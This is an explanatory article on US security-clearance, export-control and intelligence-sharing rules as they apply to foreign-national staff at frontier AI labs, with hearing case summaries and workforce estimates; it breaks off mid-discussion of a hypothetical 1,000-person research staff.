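# Foreign nationals at frontier AI labs and access to classified threat intelligence

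## Classified threat briefings and the legal status of lab staff

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, that train some of the most capable AI models. US intelligence agencies collect information about foreign states that try to steal from these companies or sabotage them. Much of that information is classified, meaning that only people the government has approved may see it. Agencies share some of this classified information in threat briefings, which are meetings or documents that may describe an adversary's plans, methods or targets. With rare exceptions, the government approves only US citizens, but many of the people who build and guard the models are citizens of other countries.

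In a hypothetical case, a source inside a foreign intelligence service tells an American agency that the service plans to steal the weights of a lab's newest model. The service has found a flaw in the software that issues temporary passwords for the lab's storage system, and it plans to exploit the flaw within the month. One engineer at the lab wrote most of that software and could fix it in an afternoon. But she is from Bangalore and works on an H-1B, the usual temporary visa for skilled workers, so under the ordinary rules the agency may not tell her what it knows.

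Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to any input. They are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the research, the data or the training run, and can try to remove the lab's safeguards. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) attributes foreign states' interest in American AI research generally to much the same motive, closing a technological gap without the cost and time of development.

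That article covers a House Intelligence Committee hearing of 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, thought American counterintelligence had fallen well behind. Both were giving their judgment as former officials. The past cases that Defense One cites concern data on military aircraft and "distillation" (a developer covertly using another company's model to improve its own) rather than stolen weights.

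In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days from early June to form partnerships with willing companies and help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and helping with personnel vetting, meaning checks on a person's background, contacts and conduct. Trump did not specify which employees could receive the intelligence, but older rules determine who can receive any that is classified.

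### What a briefing can hold and an advisory cannot

Agencies also publish advisories that everyone at a lab can read, regardless of nationality. An advisory can describe an attack technique, list the software flaws that attackers exploit and recommend fixes, but it has to leave out anything that would help a foreign intelligence service work out how the agency got its information.

Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current limits on classification. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it or had it produced; if it falls under one of eight subjects; and if the official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could do. Several of the eight subjects closely fit a threat briefing, including intelligence activities, sources and methods; information from foreign governments, whose unauthorised disclosure officials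 must *presume* to be damaging; and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security.

In the invented case, an advisory might tell AI companies to check the systems that issue their passwords. It could include little more, because the software is the lab's own and any useful description of the flaw would point to the lab. The briefing could name the foreign service, the model it wants, the flaw and the month. It might even explain how far to trust the report, which would reveal something about where it came from. Those details make the warning useful, but they would also endanger the source. If the service learned that the Americans knew the month, it could investigate which of its own people had known it.

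Some classified warnings can also be issued in unclassified form. Under the same White House order, officials should, where practicable, put the classified part of a document in an addendum or write a version at the lowest possible classification level, including an unclassified one. How much of the original warning these versions include varies from case to case.

Under the rule about government ownership and control, the model weights are not classified, because a lab that trains a model with its own money for its own customers ordinarily holds information that the government neither owns nor controls. The engineer can therefore work with the weights every day, even though she may not be told who is planning to steal them.

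### Levels of classification and conditions of access

Classified information has three levels, based on the harm a leak could do. An official marks information *Confidential* when they can reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, *Secret* when the damage would be serious, and *Top Secret* when it would be "exceptionally grave". An official who is in significant doubt about the level has to choose the lower one. A person cleared for one level is also eligible for the levels below it.

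The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) describes Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) as a category of classified information with its own restrictions on handling and access and higher standards for the people who want to see it. People often mistake SCI for a fourth classification level, above Top Secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's rulebook for companies that do classified work, defines SCI as intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes and that agencies must keep inside formal access systems.

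For threat briefings, whether a report is sensitive compartmented information (SCI) matters more than whether it is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A report from a human source inside a foreign service would very probably be SCI, so an ordinary Top Secret clearance would not be enough to read it. The reader would need a separate approval, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) lists US citizenship as the first threshold criterion for that approval.

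At every level, Obama's order imposes three conditions before a person may have access:

- **Eligibility.** An agency head, or someone acting for the agency head, has decided in the person's favour.
- **A nondisclosure agreement.** The person has signed one that the government approves.
- **Need to know.** The person needs this particular information for an authorised task.

Eligibility is what most people mean by a security clearance. President Bill Clinton set the standard for it in *Executive Order 12968* (1995). Investigators examine the applicant's history, and officials then judge whether it shows loyalty to the United States, honesty, discretion, sound judgment and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Any doubt counts against the applicant. Nobody has a right to eligibility, and neither a job title nor a government contract confers it. The order also limits eligibility to US citizens,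 with narrow exceptions.

The nondisclosure agreement binds the individual to the US government, not to the employer, and the employee signs it before a witness. If a contractor's employee refuses to sign, the company must withhold the classified information and report the refusal.

Need to know is easy to underestimate. The person who already holds the information makes this decision, one recipient and one piece of information at a time. In Clinton's definition the recipient must require it "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". A high clearance does not satisfy that test, and neither does seniority. For company staff the Code of Federal Regulations ties the need to work on a classified contract or programme. A lab's wish to protect its own property is not obviously either of these things, so an agency that wants to brief a lab may first have to connect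 the briefing with some government programme. (The company itself will normally need approval too, in the form of a facility clearance.)

If the agency decides that helping the lab defend its weights is a proper government function, the engineer has as strong a claim to need the information as anyone at the lab, and she would gladly sign the agreement. The only requirement she fails is eligibility, and she fails it before any background investigation begins.

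Most of her American colleagues could not attend tomorrow's briefing either, because they have never held a clearance. Unlike her, though, many of them could probably get one if the lab or an agency sponsored them.

### Who counts as foreign, and under which rules

Two sets of rules sort the staff of a lab by status, and the two do not draw the line in the same place.

The rules on classified information turn on citizenship. A foreign national, for these purposes, is anyone who is not a US citizen. (Strictly, the Code of Federal Regulations also leaves out a small group of non-citizen US nationals, such as people born in American Samoa.)

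Export controls, by contrast, restrict the sending of sensitive technology abroad, and they also apply inside the United States through the concept of a *deemed export*. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. But "foreign person" is a narrower term than "foreign national". *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempts permanent residents (green card holders) and a group the statute calls protected individuals. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives refugees and people with asylum as examples of that group. The separate rules for arms exports make the same exemptions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.63 Foreign person*.

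| Status | Foreign national? | Foreign person under export rules? | Eligible for a clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | No | No | Yes, after a favourable investigation |
| Naturalised citizen | No | No | Yes, on the same terms |
| Dual national (US citizenship and another) | No | No | Yes; officials may look at the foreign tie |
| Permanent resident (green card) | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |
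| Visa holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Foreign-born" (a statistical label) | Depends on citizenship today | Depends on citizenship or residence today | Only if now a US citizen |

The permanent resident row causes the most confusion. Suppose the lab needs an export licence to let the engineer work with some controlled technology, and she gets her green card next spring. The lab then no longer needs the licence, and she may receive the technology on the same footing as a citizen. Once the lab uploads a copy of the card, the Bureau of Industry and Security stops requiring yearly reports on her.

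Permanent residency does not change a foreign national's eligibility for access to classified information. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared companies, states in *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* that people who are not US citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance". An LAA is a rare permission, no higher than Secret and tied to one project, and DCSA does not count it as a clearance. A permanent resident can therefore lawfully receive export-controlled technology but cannot hold a clearance, even at the Confidential level.

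The phrase "US person", which lawyers and recruiters often use, makes this harder to see because it generally includes permanent residents as well as citizens. Once the engineer has her green card, she is eligible for a vacancy open to "US persons" but not for one that requires a clearance.

Until then she is a foreign person, but the lab needs a licence to share technology with her only if it would need one to send the same technology to her country, and even then an exception may apply. If someone has two foreign citizenships, the one acquired last generally counts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would normally be treated as Canadian.

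An employee's status as a "foreign person" under export rules can suddenly affect their access to models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its own foreign-person employees also lost access during that time. Under the usual export definition, green card holders are not foreign persons, but they are still foreign nationals and are just as ineligible for a clearance as the employees who lost access.

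Neither restriction applies to naturalised citizens. A naturalisation certificate is acceptable proof of citizenship for a clearance application, and Clinton's order bars the government from discriminating by national origin in granting access. If the engineer takes the oath, she becomes eligible to apply on the same terms as a citizen by birth.

A naturalised citizen's application may still take more explaining. Lawyers who represent applicants advise in ClearanceJobs (2026), a news site for clearance holders and applicants, that birth abroad, a second citizenship, foreign property and relatives overseas do not automatically bar anyone but can raise concerns. Under the government's guidelines, quoted in ClearanceJobs (2017), a US citizen's other citizenship is not disqualifying without an objective showing that it conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to conceal it. For SCI,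 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive may require a condition or a waiver if an applicant has close relatives who are not US citizens. A naturalised engineer whose parents still live in Bangalore can therefore be cleared, though it may take longer.

"Foreign-born" is a statistical label, not a legal status under either set of rules, though writers often use it when they mean "foreign national". Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That 70 percent includes naturalized citizens, who can hold Top Secret clearances, and, as the estimate is worded, US-born citizens who earned their degrees abroad. The share who are foreign nationals must therefore be lower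 than 70 percent, but the estimate does not show how much lower.

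## The citizenship rule and its exceptions

The engineer from Bangalore cannot attend the briefing because Clinton's 1995 order allows agencies to grant eligibility "only to employees who are United States citizens". The order defines "employees" to include the staff of any contractor, licensee or grantee of an agency, and anyone else who acts for an agency if the agency head so decides. An engineer at a lab with a classified government contract therefore counts as an "employee" even if she has never worked in a government office.

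The Pentagon included the rule in its regulation for companies, at title 32, section 117.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A contractor must "make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. It may request clearances only for the minimum number of staff its contracts need, so a lab cannot get fifty Americans cleared now in case a warning comes later. While the full investigation is still running, citizens, but not non-citizens, can sometimes get temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year.

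### Reasons for drawing the line at citizenship

Clinton did not explain in the order why he made citizenship the rule, but his other requirements suggest what he wanted it to guard against. He listed what an applicant's history must show, including loyalty and freedom from coercion, and set conditions on access for foreigners.

Allegiance is the obvious possible reason for the citizenship rule, but officials do not treat citizenship as proof of loyalty. A naturalised citizen has sworn loyalty to the United States, while a foreign national has not and may owe duties to another government. However, a spy can take the oath too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as Directive 4, which officials use to judge applicants, state that "There is no positive test for allegiance". Officials instead look for warning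 signs, such as support for acts against the United States.

The rule also doesn't exclude US citizens who hold other citizenships. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, Harvey (2026), an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the Pentagon body that hears disputed clearance cases for company staff, considered an engineer who became a US citizen in 2020 and was also a citizen of Israel and Russia. The engineer had served in the Israeli army reserve until 2006 and renewed his Israeli passport in 2023. Harvey found that he had resolved the concern about preferring a foreign country, but refused the clearance because of foreign influence.

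A second worry is that American investigators cannot easily check a life lived abroad, since they may have no way to interview an old neighbour or read a police file in another country. This is a good reason for a rule about where people have lived, which is only loosely related to citizenship. An Indian who has studied and worked in California for twelve years has extensive American records. By contrast, the applicant in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026) was American by birth but moved to Taiwan as a toddler, grew up there and came back in 2018 for college. The citizenship rule let him apply for a clearance around 2022, when investigators had only a few years of his adult life in the United States to examine.

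A foreign government can also pressure someone through relatives, property or a passport the person needs. How much pressure a person faces depends on the government and on who lives within its reach. A British engineer whose family is all in Leeds would be harder for Beijing to pressure than an American whose parents live in Chengdu. Citizenship still makes some difference, because a visa holder who loses a job may have to go home, where the home government can reach them. That argument is weaker for permanent residents, who can stay in the United States without the job.

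Clinton's conditions on foreigners suggest another reason, which fits a citizenship rule better than the others do. Foreign nationals may see information only up to the level that the United States has found releasable to the country of which they are *currently* a citizen. In effect, the government treats telling a person almost like telling that person's state, much as the deemed-export rule does for technology. If that is right, the decision belongs with the officials who decide what to share with foreign governments, and a spotless personal record isn't enough to settle it. The reasoning assumes that people are more likely to pass secrets to their own country than to any other. Whether nationality predicts espionage is a separate, empirical question.

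A citizenship rule is also easy to apply. Anyone can check a passport, whereas weighing a person's ties and character takes months of skilled work. This trade-off is reasonable where a citizen can do the job about as well, but it looks much worse where, as with the password software, the person who understands the system is foreign.

### How a limited access authorization works

The main exception for company staff is the limited access authorization, or LAA. Clinton allowed for limited access by foreigners in his order, and the Pentagon's regulation adds conditions for industry. Putting the two together, a company has to get through the following steps:

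1. **Contract.** The company needs a specific government contract that involves specified classified information.
2. **Skill.** The foreign employee must have "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that the contract urgently needs.
3. **No available citizen.** The company must not have ready access to a US citizen who could do the work and who is either cleared or clearable, meaning that the person could probably get a clearance if sponsored.
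4. **Sponsor.** A senior official at the agency that issued the contract has to approve the request. The agency that supervises the company's security then decides whether to grant it.
5. **Release to the home country.** A US disclosure authority must have determined that the information is releasable to the country of which the employee is a citizen.
6. **Investigation.** Investigators must be able to look properly into the last ten years of the employee's life, and must pursue any doubts further.
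7. **Access.** The employee may see the specified information, up to Secret.
8. **Cancellation.** The agency has to end the access when the need for it ends. The employee cannot appeal the finding that the need is over, and work on another contract would call for a new request.

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) makes sense for the kind of job its drafters seem to have had in mind. Suppose the Pentagon hires a lab to protect one of its classified networks, and the design documents are Secret. An Indian engineer at the lab wrote the only software that can do the job, and no American could learn it in time. If the Pentagon is willing to release the documents to India, the lab could ask for an LAA that covers only those documents.

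Information must be releasable to the LAA holder's country, but the Code of Federal Regulations excludes several kinds of information even then. No LAA covers Top Secret information, nuclear-weapons information in the categories called Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, or communications security information, which concerns codes and the equipment that uses them. An LAA also does not cover classified material that another government supplied, information that another government gave in confidence, or anything whose foreign disclosure the United States has prohibited even in part. NATO information is also excluded, except for citizens of NATO countries under a special procedure.

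The list also includes "Intelligence information", with no exception for allies or for low levels of classification. This entry alone rules out most classified threat briefings, because a report that a foreign service plans to steal a model is intelligence information whether an official marks it Secret or Confidential. The bar on material from other governments rules out some of any that remain, since an American agency may well hear about a plot from a friendly government.

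### Why a flow of threat briefings does not fit

Even without the bar on intelligence, an LAA would be an awkward way to keep foreign staff informed. The agency has to specify the information in advance, but a warning is useful because nobody knew its contents beforehand. A warning might concern a flaw in the password software one week and a recruiter who approaches staff at conferences the next, and it is hard to see how one authorisation could list both.

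A lab may also have no classified contract that covers the defence of its own weights. An agency could write one, but it would still have to show that no suitable citizen was readily available. One of the engineer's American colleagues could receive the warning and read through her code to find the flaw. He might take two weeks to do what she could do in an afternoon, and he might miss something, but a cautious official could reasonably say that a citizen was available. The regulation does not make clear how much slower or worse the citizen has to be before he no longer counts as suitable.

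Timing is also a problem for her. In the invented case, the foreign service plans to act within the month. An American colleague with no clearance might receive temporary eligibility before then, while she would have to wait for approvals from several officials and for an investigation that may reach back to her years in Bangalore.

Section 117.2 of the industrial regulation leaves agencies free to give access directly to any individual they designate, as long as they follow Clinton's order and the other rules that apply. The order does not bar foreigners from all intelligence, and an agency head, or the senior official who runs the agency's personnel security, may make exceptions "to further substantial national security interests". So an agency head who wanted to tell the engineer about the flaw could probably find the legal authority, provided the information was not compartmented and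 the agency that produced it agreed. That might work for one engineer and one alarming report, but not for a briefing every fortnight, because a senior official would have to take responsibility for the risk of each exception.

### Compartmented intelligence and release markings

Exceptions are harder to get for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which has its own citizenship requirement under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 704. The head of an intelligence agency may make exceptions to the directive's other personal standards if they find the risk "manageable and acceptable", but only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee may make an exception to the citizenship requirement. The request must come with a "letter of compelling need" based on specific national security considerations.

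An exception granted by one agency may also be hard to use at another. Intelligence agencies have to accept each other's access decisions when they carry no conditions, deviations or waivers, but an exception to the citizenship rule would go into the shared database as a departure from the standard. If the National Security Agency obtained an exception for the engineer, the CIA could still want to review her case itself before sharing anything with her.

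The Pentagon cannot settle the matter on its own either, although it supervises most cleared companies. It noted in the preamble to the industrial regulation, published in the Federal Register in December 2020, that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "retains authority" over access to intelligence sources, methods and activities.

Agencies also mark intelligence documents to show whether they may go to foreigners. NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") excludes everyone who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents, unless the agency that produced the information agrees to release it. REL TO ("authorised for release to") is followed by a list of countries. A document marked REL TO USA, GBR may go to Britain, and one marked REL TO USA, FVEY may go to the whole Five Eyes intelligence partnership, made up of the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

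Such a marking covers release to a country but does not make any particular citizen of that country eligible, though a British or Australian engineer might assume it does. An official in London who holds a British clearance and needs the report for her work may receive it through government channels, but a British engineer in San Francisco with no clearance may not.

The rules for NATO information show how the United States could rely on allies to vet their own citizens. The Pentagon's regulation allows a citizen of a NATO country to see NATO information if the person's own government certifies that they hold a NATO clearance, but only for work on a specific NATO contract. The same passage makes no such allowance for intelligence. For now, allied nationality helps mainly in small ways. An agency head who wants to make an exception for a Briton may find that someone has already approved the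 report for release to Britain, whereas for an Indian that decision might still have to be made. The British government could also brief its own citizen, if it held the report and its arrangement with Washington allowed that.

### Citizens who still may not qualify

A passport gets an applicant as far as the investigation. After that, officials apply the thirteen guidelines in Directive 4, which range from debts to drug use. Two of them deal with foreign ties. (A company can borrow the same guidelines for its own vetting, without any clearance in prospect.)

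*Foreign preference* concerns what the applicant has done. Before June 2017, according to ClearanceJobs, exercising the rights of a foreign citizenship could be disqualifying. Now neither exercising those rights nor holding dual citizenship is disqualifying on its own. Officials may still ask about a foreign government job, a hidden passport or a failure to use a U.S. passport when leaving the United States.

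*Foreign influence* concerns the people and property through which a foreign state could pressure or manipulate the applicant. It causes far more trouble for immigrants, because an applicant can fail without having done anything wrong. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells officials to consider whether contact with a relative, friend or colleague abroad creates a "heightened risk" of such pressure or manipulation, and whether the country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. An applicant can answer the concern by showing that the contact is casual and rare, that the relatives live somewhere that makes a conflict of interest unlikely, or that the applicant's own ties to the United States are so deep that officials can expect them to put American interests first.

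If officials at the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, are not satisfied, they send the applicant a statement of reasons. The applicant can take the case to an administrative judge, and either side can then appeal to a board. The judges publish their decisions without the applicant's name. Those decisions cover only disputed applications, so they show how officials reason in hard cases but not how often naturalised citizens get a clearance without a dispute.

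Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, granted a clearance to a professor with more foreign ties than most lab engineers have. He was born in Spain, became a U.S. citizen in 2014 and still had his Spanish passport. His parents lived in Spain, and he saw them about twice a year. He had advised research institutes and companies that took money from the Spanish government, and he had founded two American companies with former doctoral students from China. After the hearing he resigned from two Spanish advisory boards. The government offered evidence about China but none about Spain. By then, one of the former students had left the company he and the professor had founded, and the other had reduced the professor's role in the other company.

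The outcome can be very different when an applicant's close relatives live in a country that the Pentagon's judges consider hostile. The judges call a country hostile if its policies consistently threaten US national security, even in peacetime, and they put a "very heavy burden" on the applicant to show that the relatives are not a risk.

### Four people at one lab

Suppose the agency in the invented case now offers to brief four of the lab's staff, all equally good at their jobs. The first is a British engineer on a work visa, and the second is the engineer from Bangalore, who by now has her green card. The third is a naturalised American whose parents live in China, and the fourth is an American by birth whose spouse is foreign.

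The British engineer cannot have a clearance. The lab could seek an LAA for him on a suitable contract, and he would be a better candidate than most because the United States shares a good deal of classified information with Britain. But the report about the theft is intelligence information, so the LAA could not cover it, even if an official had marked it for release to Britain. If the report is compartmented, he would need an exception from the Director of National Intelligence. He will probably hear only what the agency can say in unclassified form.

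The engineer from Bangalore is in the same position, despite her green card. She may have lived in the United States longer than the British engineer, and investigators may find her last ten years easier to check, but neither fact makes her eligible for a clearance. She may have an advantage in that she can usually apply for citizenship after five years as a permanent resident. If she became a citizen, her parents in India would fall under the guideline on foreign influence. Berry Legal's *How Does Foreign Influence Affect a Security Clearance?* puts India among the countries that "fall in between", and says that the firm rarely sees cases about Britain. That is one firm's experience, but it suggests that she would have a reasonable chance of getting a clearance.

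The naturalised citizen with parents in China can apply today, but his chances are probably poor. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, Harvey (2026) ruled on a mechanical engineer in almost exactly his position. The man had come to the United States as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate and become a citizen in 2022, which ended his Chinese citizenship. His wife and three daughters were American, and his supervisor called him one of the company's top employees. His mother had been a front desk clerk at a hospital. His father was a retired government agency clerk who had had a stroke. He spoke to them once or twice a week, mostly about health and family.

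Harvey denied the clearance in July 2026. He stated that he was making no finding against the man's loyalty. He was concerned that Chinese officials could use the parents to coerce their son, for instance by stopping their pensions. The parents' obscurity did not help the man's case, because earlier decisions had held that obscurity is no measure of the risk. The man's parents-in-law, also Chinese citizens, had moved to the United States in 2024 and 2025, and Harvey decided the allegations about them in the man's favour. An applicant in this position may therefore help his case most by bringing his parents to America, though a parent who has had a stroke may be unwilling or unable to move.

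Many years in the United States do not necessarily resolve the problem either. Lynch (2018), in *ISCR Case No. 16-03625*, denied a clearance to a man who had come from China in 1985 and been a U.S. citizen for twenty years. He was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a naturalised citizen is treated like any other. Clinton's order forbids discrimination by national origin, and the judges formally comply, since they ask where an applicant's relatives live and not where the applicant was born. For a first-generation immigrant, the two questions usually have much the same answer. The government's best argument is that the danger to the parents is real regardless of the applicant's merit, and an applicant who loves them is easier to blackmail.

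The American by birth has the strongest position on paper, but her case depends on where her husband is from. Tully Legal's *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work* describes a favourable decision from April 2025 for an applicant whose spouse was from Kyrgyzstan. With a British husband, she could expect even less difficulty.

A husband from China would raise more concern, even if he had become a US citizen. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026) concerns an American whose wife grew up in China and became a US citizen in 2022. He spoke no Chinese and his parents-in-law spoke no English, so he had little contact with them. A judge granted him a clearance in December 2025. The government appealed, and two months later the Appeal Board reversed the decision. The board did not mention where he was born or rely on it in its reasoning.

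The board presumes that people feel affection or obligation towards their spouse's close family, and the husband had not shown otherwise. His wife had gone from talking to her parents every week or two to about once a month because she feared that he would lose his job over the clearance. The board gave this little weight, since her feelings for her parents had not changed. She also spoke every week to a cousin with whom she had been "raised as sisters". The couple's home, their savings and their disabled child, who had lived in the United States since birth, did not outweigh the relatives in China.

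## How many lab employees the rule excludes

Two of the four people in the last example were foreign nationals, so the rule excluded them completely. Outsiders cannot make the same count for a real lab because no lab is known to publish the citizenship of its staff. Just Security also describes company-level figures as not public.

The labs could quickly make a rough count of the employees the rule excludes from their Form I-9 records. Every US employer has to complete this form for each new hire, who attests on it to being a citizen, a non-citizen national, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. The form records a person's status on the day of hiring, so the count would wrongly treat anyone who has naturalised since as a non-citizen.

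In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. The company warned that its positions on AI policy could lead to visa or immigration actions against its personnel, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) points out that the warning included no workforce figure. Rahman cites government data showing that 219 people were approved for H-1B visas through Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count leaves out green card holders and people on other visas, and it may include some who have since left the company or become citizens.

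Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon is also not known to have produced a count of employees by citizenship. When the Pentagon cited the company's foreign workforce as a security risk, Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic replied in a sworn declaration that such concerns were not unique to Anthropic and that the company took extensive precautions.

### Foreign-born, foreign-educated and foreign national

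People who study the AI workforce have to work from what researchers make public, such as papers, CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Those usually reveal where someone studied, sometimes where they were born, and hardly ever which passport they hold. The three can come apart in almost any combination:

| Invented researcher | Foreign-born? | First degree from abroad? | Foreign national? |
|---|---|---|---|
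| Born and educated in Bangalore, now on a work visa | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Born in Seoul, came to MIT at eighteen, now on a work visa | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Born in Beijing, studied at Tsinghua, naturalised in 2022 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Born in Lagos, moved to Texas at five, naturalised | Yes | No | **No** |
| Born in Ohio, took a first degree at Oxford | No | Yes | **No** |

Nearly all foreign nationals in the United States were born abroad, so the foreign-born share of any group is an upper limit on the share that the citizenship rule excludes. The true figure is lower because some immigrants have naturalised. About half of all immigrants in the country have become citizens, but that average includes retirees and people who arrived last month, and nobody knows what the share is among immigrants at the labs.

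A count of foreign nationals based on first degrees can be too high or too low. It wrongly includes the naturalised Tsinghua graduate and the Ohioan with a foreign first degree, and it misses the MIT graduate from Seoul. The total would be right only if the two kinds of error happened to be equally common.

### What the published figures measure

The 70 percent estimate for leading AI researchers comes from *Voices of Innovation*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in July 2023. CSET drew up three lists of 100 researchers with US affiliations, based on AI papers from 2010 to 2021. One list ranked researchers by number of papers, another by citations, and the third by h-index, a score that is high for researchers with many frequently cited papers. Some researchers appeared on more than one list, so the three lists included 217 different people.

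CSET then searched public sources for each person's history. It counted anyone who was born, went to high school or earned any degree abroad. It did not count people whose history was unclear, which lowers the figure a little. The largest group, 50 people, came from China, followed by 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom. CSET said it was making no claims about anyone's legal immigration status.

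Most of these people are also not lab employees. About 74 percent held university posts when they published the papers, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022. Someone who came to Stanford from Shanghai in 1990 would have had plenty of time to become a citizen by then, so the share of foreign nationals among the 217 was probably well below 70 percent. The figure could be too high or too low for a lab in 2026, because a lab that hires many recent graduates will have more people who are still on visas.

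MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers a younger and broader group. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, studied people whose papers were accepted to NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, in December 2022. It assigned each person a country of origin based on where they earned their undergraduate degree. Of those working at US institutions, 75 percent were of American or Chinese origin, up from 58 percent in 2019. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the split as 38 percent Chinese and 37 percent American, so about 63 percent did not have an undergraduate degree from an American institution.

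MacroPolo recorded where researchers went to college, not their citizenship, so that 63 percent is not the share of foreign nationals. MacroPolo encouraged this misreading by writing that 42 percent of top researchers worldwide were "foreign nationals currently working in a different country". US institutions also include universities, where many authors are foreign doctoral students who may never work at a lab.

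The Economist produced the most recent update by applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, with almost 4,000 authors. Among those at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had a first degree from China and about as many had one from America, much the same as three years earlier. The newspaper cautioned that NeurIPS may not represent the field. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, which may publish less. Both factors would make the Chinese share higher at NeurIPS than at the labs.

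Just Security credits MacroPolo with a different "update", based on 2024 conferences, which found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. This figure is best ignored. It also appears on a website that carries MacroPolo's name, but MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish no new work on its site. One article there, Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot's *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* (2020), is dated June 2020 but reports on papers from a 2024 conference, so someone must have changed it later. The figure is also hard to believe because The Economist found that 68 percent of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China.

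Even a careful count of researchers' origins becomes less useful the longer they stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that of the 100 who had been at US institutions, 87 still were. Some of those 87 will have become citizens since 2019, but a count based on first degrees would still classify all of them as Chinese.

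### Evidence from inside the labs

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg named eleven researchers who were joining Meta's new Superintelligence Lab. According to a memo that Metz and Tan saw, all eleven were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China. But these were star hires at one company, and Metz and Tan did not report their citizenships. An immigrant who arrived as a student in 2005 could easily be an American citizen by now.

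The Economist traced a larger sample, 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half of the 35 percent at NeurIPS, even though the NeurIPS figure counted only first degrees. Part of the gap must come from OpenAI's list, which includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. The rest could reflect the bias in the conference sample, or OpenAI may employ fewer graduates of Chinese institutions than other places do. The finding covers only Chinese degrees, so it can't show how many contributors came from India, Britain or anywhere else.

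One direct estimate comes from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. He told a reporter in March 2026 that foreign nationals likely make up 50 to 65 percent of research teams at frontier labs. He cited a talent tracker that put researchers of Chinese origin at roughly 40 percent of top AI talent at US institutions, and said the range matched his own experience "on the ground".

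Hammond's estimate is an informed guess. The top of his range, 65 percent, is almost the same as the share of NeurIPS authors at US institutions who lack an American first degree. It could be right only if the labs resemble the conference and naturalised citizens with foreign degrees are about as numerous as foreign nationals with American ones. For the bottom of the range to be right, the number of foreign nationals would have to be about a fifth lower than the number of people with foreign first degrees, which seems easier to believe. A high number also helps Hammond's argument that a penalty for employing foreigners would disqualify every major AI company, though his estimate may still be right.

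### A research staff of 1,000

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and research engineers, none of whom holds a clearance. If Hammond's range is right, the citizenship rule excludes 500 to 650 of them.

The remaining 350 to 500 are citizens, but not all of them could get a clearance. Some would never apply because the application asks about relatives, foreign contacts, money and drug use, and the nondisclosure agreement remains binding long after the job ends. Others dislike intelligence agencies on principle, or use cannabis, which is legal in California but still a concern under the federal guidelines. The table assumes that 80 percent of citizens would be willing to apply, but this figure isn't based on a survey.

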